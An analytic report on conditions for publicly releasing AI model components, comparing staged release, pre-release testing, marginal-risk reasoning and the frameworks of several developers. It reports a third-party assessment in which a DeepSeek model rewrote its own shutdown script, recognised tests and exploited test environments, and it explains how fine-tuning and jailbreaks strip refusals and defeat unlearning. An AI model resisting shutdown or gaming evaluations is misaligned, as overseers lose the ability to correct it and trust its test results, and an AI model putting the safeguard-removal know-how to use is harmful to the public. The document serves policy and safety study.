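# Conditions on the public release of AI model components: documentation, record-keeping, oversight and limits of use

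## What developers release and what conditions they can attach

A release condition is anything an AI developer requires of itself or its users when it makes part of an AI system public. The developer may test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, attach a licence that forbids certain uses, or ask people who they are before they download it. Most of the argument over such conditions concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. Anyone with the weights and the hardware to load them can run and change the model without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so release conditions now affect models close to the most advanced.

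### The components

Developers rarely publish a whole system. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases companies advertise as "open" leave out the training data or much of the code. They therefore prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source", which implies a more complete release than most of these are.

The weights matter most, because they hold the result of an expensive training process. An outsider who has them can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material. Fine-tuning can add a language or a medical vocabulary, but it can also remove the model's refusals. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Running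 a large model is still expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, even at reduced numerical precision, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. By contrast, a small model that DeepSeek derived from R1 runs on a personal computer.

Developers can release two kinds of code: inference code, which loads the weights and turns a prompt into an answer, and training code, which shows how they made the model. With the training code, the data and enough computing power, an outsider can try to reproduce the model. Code that depends on a company's private libraries usually will not run elsewhere, so a developer can publish it without giving outsiders much they can use.

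When developers release training data, outsiders can check it for bias, personal information and hazardous material, and use it to train their own models. Developers have used the Pile, a 1,346-gigabyte text collection from the research group EleutherAI, to train many later models, including Meta's LLaMA. Developers withhold data because of privacy, consent and intellectual property concerns.

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a service puts before every conversation. Publishing it shows users which rules the service uses. Someone who runs the weights at home can copy the prompt, rewrite it or leave it out.

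Safety classifiers, or guard models, are separate models that check prompts and answers for dangerous content. A company building a product on open weights can install a published classifier instead of developing one, but it doesn't have to. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such filters very valuable to release but trivial for users to disable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that classifiers help against accidents and unskilled abusers but do nothing against a determined abuser.

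### What a developer gives up

A hosted service keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Users send text through a website or an API (a connection for other software) and get text back. The developer can log requests, limit their number, block an account, tighten a filter or replace the model. If the developer publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over the copies people download.

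Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

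Taking the files down does not help much either. A developer can remove weights from Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which files can be removed. NTIA notes a partial exception for large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request can have some effect.

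People get round the safeguards of hosted models too, using cleverly worded prompts. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its safety training. But the company can respond when it notices. The lasting difference is that a developer can openly release a hosted model at any time but can never undo that release.

### From closed to open

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes a field in which researchers at first shared nearly everything, routinely uploading code and trained models. The code served as a lab notebook, and the model let other scientists check the reported results. Researchers released models with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", treating them as objects of science rather than as machines that might do harm.

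OpenAI departed from this custom in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (weights), and held back the others for fear of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In this approach, called staged release, the developer widens access in steps and studies each step before taking the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) also describes the contract under which outside institutions could study the larger versions early, which contained most of the conditions that developers have tried since. Partners could use the model only for approved purposes and could not pass it on. They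 had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved by delaying the full release of GPT-2. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse, no direct misuse, and little sign that the people discussing it had the skill to carry it out. This evidence is weak because, as OpenAI's staff acknowledged, governments and serious criminals are much harder to observe. A staged release also delays access only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. By November, OpenAI had accepted that motivated people could reproduce its results whatever it did.

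The first systematic account of the options came four years later. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the systems of 2018 to 2022 along six levels:

- fully closed, with access only inside the developer's organisation;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, usually a simple page for typing prompts;
- cloud or API access, which allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning;
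- downloadable, with the weights public and some other components withheld;
- fully open, with every component available.

Staged release does not quite fit in this list, because it is a way of moving between levels. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, which was released in stages, would now count as downloadable. Developers can separately choose to gate a hosted service or a download, restricting it to approved people. Gating works much better for a hosted service, because the developer can revoke access.

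Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure until they are released. Stability AI began with a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The release of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was more orderly. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model was better at finding security flaws than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai widened access through the API, and on 28 August it published the weights on Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework. The process also took only two weeks, whereas OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, a far weaker model.

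### Six kinds of condition

Tests before release bind only the developer and have no effect once the model has been downloaded. The developer measures what the model can do and decides whether to publish it, often by considering marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), for example, describes DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, which sorts models into three tiers with increasingly strict requirements.

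Developers can build limits into the weights they release. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and some keep dangerous material out of the training data. These limits constrain anyone who runs the model unmodified. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo refusal training. Data filtering is considerably harder to undo because the model never learned the material, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

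Documentation requires the developer to record information but places no obligations on the reader. Developers usually document a model with a model card, which describes its purpose, training, performance and limits. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. Both are as useful after download as before, provided they stay with the downloaded copy.

Use terms (licences and acceptable use policies) bind the people who accept them. They range from permissive licences, which allow almost anything, to licences that forbid specific uses. The terms still apply after download, but the developer cannot see what users are doing and has to discover and pursue any breach. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

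Record-keeping starts at download, when a developer or hosting platform can ask for a name, an affiliation or agreement to terms, and keep a log. Any terms bind the person who downloads the file, but the log does not record later transfers, such as when that person sends the file to a colleague. Solaiman identified this as the loophole in gated downloads.

Under continuing responsibility, the developer promises to take reports of problems after release, warn users, publish corrected versions and stop supporting a bad one. These promises can bind the developer for years, but their reach is limited. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, written by Partnership on AI for companies that release models, recommends monitoring public feedback on openly released models but notes that a developer cannot decommission systems that others have built from its weights.

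The most dependable conditions are those a developer imposes on itself, and the most important of these stop applying once the component is published. Restraining users after that depends on their cooperation, a court, or a safeguard they cannot easily remove. The mix of conditions also varies by component.

| Component | Conditions that can apply | What remains once an outsider has a copy |
|---|---|---|
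| Weights | Capability tests, built-in limits, model card, licence, gated download, corrected versions | Built-in limits until someone trains them away; licence terms, if the developer can detect a breach |
| Inference code | Security review, instructions, licence, later fixes | Licence terms; fixes only for those who install them |
| Training code | Review for misuse, documentation, licence, access for approved researchers | Licence terms |
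| Training data | Removal of private or hazardous material, datasheet, licence, gated download | The removals, which hold in every copy; licence terms |
| System prompts | Review before publication, notes on changes | Information only; users can drop or rewrite the text |
| Safety classifiers | Accuracy tests, documentation, licence, updates | Protection only where someone switches the classifier on |

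### What conditions can cost

Open weights are hard to control for reasons closely tied to their appeal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open weights, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, no way to withdraw it and no way to monitor its use. The first three attract users, and any condition strict enough to restore some control is likely to limit them to some extent.

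Outside scrutiny is one such benefit. Researchers with the weights can test the model's behaviour against a company's claims and attack the model with the same tools that real attackers would use. Some research requires the weights, particularly interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model between prompt and answer. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But the weights alone are not enough to reproduce a model from scratch, which also requires the data and training code.

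A more everyday reason to release weights is privacy, since a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending records to an outside company. It can also keep using the version it has tested, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change the model without notice. But the same privacy hides malicious users, and no one has found a way to give it only to legitimate ones.

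Open weights also support competition by letting smaller firms and poorly funded laboratories build on models they could not afford to train, and they let speakers of neglected languages adapt those models. NTIA gave weight to these benefits in 2024, when it found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. Security teams benefit because they can adapt a model and run it on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities or respond to a break-in, without depending on a few closed providers.

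Conditions reduce some of these benefits more than others. Early access for vetted researchers preserves much of the scrutiny and research but does not help small firms that have not been vetted. A gated download still lets a hospital keep its records on its own systems, but the hospital must identify itself. A staged release delays everyone, including security teams that might have used the model to repair their systems before attackers obtained it.

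## Testing and approval before weights are published

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so testing beforehand is the only release condition that can keep a dangerous model out of circulation altogether. The published procedures follow roughly the same steps. The developer chooses which harms to test for, tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, and estimates how much more dangerous a skilled outsider could make it. It then compares the result with models that are already available and decides whether to publish the weights. Some developers have skipped these steps. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, DeepSeek does not appear to have run any safety tests before it released V3.2 in December 2025, although the model was nearly as capable as the best American ones.

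### Choosing the risks and removing the guardrails

Developers mostly test for the same few harms. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 names cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying those who make very consequential decisions. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

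Tse and colleagues, unlike some others, leave loss of control off their list of risks for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights increases that risk. Concordia AI in Beijing, one of the two organisations behind their framework, has provided some evidence that it may.

Guardrails are the filters and other controls that a company runs on its own servers around a hosted model. They are not included when someone downloads the weights, so a test of the hosted product measures protection that the downloader will not have. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek's flagship model with and without guardrails, and compares it with its predecessor and three rivals (Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol). In tests where the DeepSeek model could prevent its own shutdown, it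 rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers attacked it with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that they adapted during testing. Guardrails improved its resistance by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia AI noticed that the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to real use. The model also tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, which can distort a capability score. Still, a threefold difference on a loss-of-control test is some evidence that open release affects that risk.

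Concordia AI's assessment also came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August, and Concordia AI released its assessment on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). By then the weights had been public for 15 weeks, though DeepSeek could still use the findings to improve its next model or warn its users.

### What a capable modifier could draw out

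Testing without guardrails shows what a downloader gets on the first day. It does not show what the model can become. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups who might misuse an open-weight model:

- ordinary users, who run the model as it comes and try jailbreaks they find online;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune it on a single server with public tools;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build it into larger software systems;
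- well-resourced actors, whose data, staff and computing power are comparable to a developer's own.

Sorting people by skill is less reassuring than it seems, because the groups can share their work. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it.

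Ordinary tests, in which someone sends prompts and grades the replies, give only a minimum estimate of how harmful a model can be. To get a better estimate, the developer has to fine-tune a copy of its own model to be as harmful as possible, as an attacker might, and then test the copy. Tse and colleagues consider this step necessary before an open release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Concordia AI's testers had only API access to V4 Pro, so their results are also a minimum estimate. Tse and colleagues cite research finding that the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so they advise developers to estimate this difference before deciding how large a model to train.

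*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. The researchers used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, training copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden target to find. The researchers then compared the altered copies with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both areas. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed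 to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is good evidence about August 2025. OpenAI knows more about training than almost any attacker and has far more computing power, so few people could have made the model much more capable that month. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the weights stay in circulation while everyone's methods, data and tools improve. The comparison with o3 also relies on OpenAI's own scale of danger.

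Thinking Machines Lab, another American company, ran a broader set of tests on Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities, as well as internal tests and tests by four outside organisations.

The internal tests had three parts. One covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. Another covered plain requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with access to tools. The last used text, images and audio in 17 languages, and paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything. The models performed in line with other open-weight models in all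 three parts.

Each outside organisation got early access to Inkling and tested a different area. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected that it was being tested. Thinking Machines Lab concluded from this evidence that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

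In reaching that conclusion, the company considered both Inkling's peak ability and whether its handling of images and audio, ease of customisation or accessibility might make an existing harmful ability easier to use. That seems right, because a model no more capable than its rivals can still be used by people who found the rivals too difficult.

### Marginal risk

Both companies relied on marginal risk, which is in principle the expected harm if the developer publishes minus the expected harm if it does not. If a criminal can already get equally good help cheaply elsewhere, the difference is close to zero, even if the model looks alarming when tested alone. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning but observe that most current evaluations do not make the comparison systematically.

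The marginal risk a developer finds depends a good deal on which models it counts as already available. A closed model may be more capable than any open one, but its provider can refuse requests, log them and ban the customer, so an attacker cannot count on it. A developer that treats closed models as fully available will find less marginal risk than one that compares its model only with other open weights. Thinking Machines Lab based its main conclusion on the stricter comparison, with open weights only, while OpenAI used both.

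A more serious objection is that many small increases add up. Each developer compares its model with the latest rival, so the starting point rises with every release. Suppose that each new model raises the expected harm by 5% over the one before, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After 14 releases the expected harm has almost doubled, and nobody has broken their own rule. (The 5% is invented; no one has a measured figure.)

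Supporters of the marginal approach can fairly reply that a developer achieves little by withholding a model when an equally dangerous one is already on Hugging Face. Legitimate users lose a useful tool, while attackers can still use the model that is already available. This is a reasonable argument about any single release, but each developer in a series of releases can make it.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increases call for a different threshold. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's policy requires assessors to record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, and the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm. But a company can record a rising total and still publish. To stop the rise, it needs a limit on total risk that does not change when competitors release stronger models.

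### DeepSeek's three tiers

The idea of setting different conditions for different levels of danger is older than DeepSeek's policy, which turned a version of it into company rules. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should decide how open to make a model based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case, not on ideology or precedent. Developers could then release capable models under suitable conditions, but would restrict access where there was a credible threat of misuse.

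DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of the rules on its website on 3 December 2026. The document was gone the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies saved by social media users. The report gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may still intend to apply the rules, or it may be revising them.

Under the published rules, each candidate is compared with the open-weight models already available to download and with the leading models available only through controlled services.

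| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, approval by the ethics committee |

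DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each of its four risk areas, and L3 in any one area triggers the strictest conditions. A model with unremarkable overall scores can therefore reach L3 because it is exceptionally good at hacking. Publishing the weights and offering the model as a hosted service require separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model can be approved for the website but not for download. Every candidate for open release must be tested without guardrails.

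Those tests cover what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 uses deception to illustrate the difference between ability and inclination, since a model may be able to deceive people without tending to. The distinction is useful for assessing the risk of accidents, but less so for deliberate misuse of open weights, because someone who wants a deceptive model can train the inclination into it.

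A red line is an outcome the developer treats as intolerable. DeepSeek takes its five red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory had tried out an earlier version in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which paired red lines with "yellow lines" as early warnings. In both cases the assessors consider where people will run the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. This analysis must show that an L3 model's remaining risk is below the red line with room to spare. For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after release.

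If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not release the model as planned. It can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

On paper this is a real constraint on a company that has built its reputation on open weights. The weak spot is L1, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 shows, although that model came out before the policy. Concordia AI found its dangerous abilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested, which would make it an L1 model. Yet its safety scores fell by 40 points or more under attack, and Concordia AI warned that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in deployment.

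L1 also reintroduces the accumulated risk. The red lines stay fixed, but DeepSeek does a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. If another company published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek would place any slightly weaker model of its own in L1 and skip the analysis, even if that model crossed the same line. DeepSeek could close this gap fairly easily by doing the analysis for every model above some fixed level of ability.

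A second omission, at least in press accounts of the policy, is testing with malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used. The accounts do mention tests with the external guardrails removed.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones by how acceptable their risk is. A model is in the green zone if its risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm. Its developer can publish the weights with documentation and basic safety practices, and should watch for reports of problems. A model is in the yellow zone if its risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the hosting platforms. A model is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, and its developer then suspends or postpones the release.

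Yellow is the difficult zone for open weights because the usual measures at this level of risk, such as identity checks, filters and supervision, do not work on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest a staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, downloads restricted to approved users, or hosting the model while the developer decides whether to release the weights. For L2, which roughly corresponds to yellow, DeepSeek only asks its assessors to consider a phased release, and otherwise releases the weights once the committee approves.

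Tse and colleagues place the boundaries between zones by considering four things together. Three are the same as in DeepSeek's red-line analysis:

- Environment covers where and under what supervision the model will run. Open weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or someone's spare room, and the developer cannot know which.
- Threat source covers the people and failures that could lead to harm. A public download is open to all four groups of potential misusers at once.
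- Capability covers what the model can do without added safeguards, including whatever a capable modifier could draw out of it.
- Resilience, the addition, covers how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. Examples include better defences against hacking and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the last determines how much society can absorb. Since open weights score worse on environment and threat source, a model can be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish at the same level of ability. The threshold can also change over time. A model that is too dangerous today might become acceptable once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Thinking Machines Lab similarly considers whether the "ecosystem" is ready as well as whether the model is safe, and expects that a model held back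 now could become safe enough to open later.

Taking resilience into account makes the judgement more realistic but also easier to skew. Open weights can help defenders, so a developer can cite the benefits of its release to justify accepting more risk. The developer usually has to decide without knowing whether defenders will move faster than attackers. Tse and colleagues also prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each of the four dimensions. Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken the rules.

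The two frameworks also differ in how they use a model's rank against its rivals. In DeepSeek's, rank determines which conditions apply. Tse and colleagues use it mainly to decide how much testing a model needs: the most intensive tests and an outside audit if it exceeds the closed frontier, standard evaluations if it matches the frontier, and simpler ones if it is well below. Their zones depend on the danger itself, which makes them less vulnerable to a slow upward drift, provided assessors do not lower their standards as stronger models become familiar.

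### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was an early trial of caution before release with a model close to the frontier. Z.ai wanted time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Subscribers to the company's coding service could use the model from the day it was announced, 14 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026).

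Z.ai's own figures show why it was worried. KIberblick took these from the model card:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding vulnerabilities in software | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a vulnerability into a working attack | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym | Attack tasks completed in two hours / six hours | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Working through a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |

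GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than two closed American models, GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6) and Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8), according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. KIberblick attributes the 83.8 to a different Anthropic model, Fable 5. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at writing attacks, as measured by ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

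These numbers are a useful test of DeepSeek's later tiers. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 had reached the closed frontier and would be L3, but on ExploitBench it was well short of the frontier and would be at most L2. Someone has to decide which benchmark matters more, because that determines whether the weights need a documented safety margin. Writing attacks seems closer to the actual harm, but attackers start by finding flaws.

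GLM-5.3 also shows how much a modifier can add to a published model. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text. GLM-5.2's weights were already public. Testing them as released would have produced a score of 24.4 on ExploitBench, although the same base model could reach 54.4 with enough further training. Few outsiders have Z.ai's staff, computing power and training environments, so this example shows what a well-resourced actor could do and is little evidence of what ordinary users could do. It supports Tse and colleagues' advice to repeat the tests after any material change in post-training, even when the base model stays the same.

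Z.ai spent the two weeks before its 28 August release on safety evaluation with its security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay achieved.

Two weeks is long enough to find an alarming fault and call off the release. It also gives software projects that learn of a flaw early a chance to repair it before the weights come out. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had already found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, about half of them of medium severity or worse. But security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Many projects would have needed far longer than two weeks, and users then have to install the repair.

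Z.ai could also use the time to train the model to refuse more requests, though people with the weights can often train such refusals away. There is little sign that Z.ai reduced the model's underlying hacking ability. The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores in the 28 August model card were the same as those Z.ai had announced on 14 August, so either the extra work left that ability intact or Z.ai did not repeat the tests.

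Tse and colleagues describe a sequence in which vetted partners came first, but Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to the hosted model on the day of the announcement. Hosting let Z.ai monitor and block those customers, which is an advantage over a public download, but the delay in publishing the weights did not keep the model's abilities from the public.

KIberblick doubts that publishing the weights helped attackers much. The full model takes up 1,508 gigabytes, and even the most heavily compressed version needs 217. Anyone with the hardware to run it could already have paid about $20 for access to a hosted model. This marginal-risk argument is reasonable for casual criminals but weaker for a professional group that wants to avoid logs and account bans, and KIberblick acknowledges that nobody can block a model that users host themselves. Compression reduces the model's quality, but it also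 means that the hardware barrier will fall as equipment gets cheaper.

On 14 August, before its partners had finished their evaluation, Z.ai said that it planned to publish the weights within two weeks. It could still have changed that plan, but a company that sets a publication date first makes it embarrassing to back out if the tests go badly. Announcing the tests and leaving the date open would have been a firmer procedure.

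The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models to exploit security flaws, and have set no end date for this requirement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3.

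### Who judges the result

In all these cases the developer set the threshold, chose the tests and judged the result. It also stood to gain from publication, because open weights bring a company users, reputation and free improvements from outsiders. Every week of delay gives a rival the chance to publish first. For this reason, 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

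DeepSeek's policy requires the people who test a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release, and an ethics committee of at least seven must approve any L2 or L3 weights. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts attend only when the company sees a need. Such a committee can catch carelessness or restrain an overeager product team, but it is less likely to resist the company's leaders, some of whom may be members.

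The thresholds give the committee wide discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek has also not committed to publishing the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin. The policy requires each model card to summarise the test results and the reasons for publishing, so outsiders would see the conclusion and some of the evidence. They could not check how wide the margin was or whether DeepSeek had measured it the same way as last time.

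Outside testing helps, but how much depends on the testers' independence, timing and authority. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the findings, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto them. The assessment contained much that was unflattering to DeepSeek, which suggests the arrangement worked, but it came after publication, too late to influence the release decision. Thinking Machines Lab brought in its four organisations before release, when their findings could still affect the decision, but like DeepSeek it gave no outsider the power to stop the release.

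The assessments of gpt-oss, Inkling and GLM-5.3 all ended in publication, which leaves outsiders without a clear example of a developer that tested a finished open-weight model, disliked the result and permanently withheld the weights. Without such an example, it is hard to tell whether a developer would keep to its threshold if a model failed. The outcomes alone do not prove that the tests were too easy, because the models may well have been acceptable and a company that abandons a release has little reason to publicise it.

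A developer could improve its testing without giving up control. It could publish its thresholds and chosen benchmarks before testing, which would make it harder to choose between CyberGym and ExploitBench after seeing the scores. It could also give outside testers the weights before release so that they can attempt the worst-case fine-tuning themselves. The weights might leak, and fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, so smaller developers would probably need help to pay for it. It would be harder to let the outside testers postpone a release until the developer has publicly answered their findings.

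## Limits built into the model itself

A developer that finds a model somewhat dangerous in testing can try to make the weights safer before publishing them. How long the added safety lasts depends mostly on whether the developer changed how the model behaves or what information it contains.

Limits built into a model's weights affect everyone who runs the file, including people who never read the limits stated in its licence or model card. A licence can forbid weapons research, but it does not change how the model answers a question about nerve agents. If the developer trained the model to refuse such questions, it will refuse them even on a computer with no internet connection. If the developer kept the relevant chemistry out of the training data, the model can provide little information about it. Users can still change the weights, so the effectiveness of these limits depends on how much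 work that takes.

### Refusal training

Language models first learn by predicting text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. In refusal training, which comes later, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the acceptable ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one copy of the model for ability and another for safety, then combining what both had learned in the final model.

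Safety training changes when a model shares its knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can bring the answers back. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 for no help to 1 for full and convincing help, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Some of the 21 had little safety training to lose, but five had extra defences against tampering. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size does not seem to protect a model.

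Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals in these tests. A company that trains a model on its customer-service records may make it refuse less often without intending to or noticing. Refusal training is still worth doing because many people run a model exactly as they downloaded it, but it gives little assurance about how the model will behave after further training.

### Removing knowledge after training

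Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model. The developer supplies one set of texts on the subject to remove and another on subjects to keep. In RMU, a common method, further training scrambles the model's internal signals when the model processes the first set and preserves them for the second. Circuit breaking similarly redirects the signals that harmful material produces.

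Tse and colleagues cite research finding that unlearning techniques obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples was enough to defeat leading methods.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared an RMU model to models trained on data filtered to remove most medical text. The RMU model was at first much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text, but it improved almost immediately when fine-tuned. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed one-thirteenth as much training text as the best filtered model to catch up with an ordinary model. A low score at release is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge has gone.

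### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can also build in defences against retraining a model for harm. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 such defences into two strategies. "Anchoring" tries to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, for example by simulating an attack during training and penalising any progress the simulated attacker makes. "Self-destruction" lets the attacker make progress, but sets up the model so that retraining it for harm also makes it incompetent.

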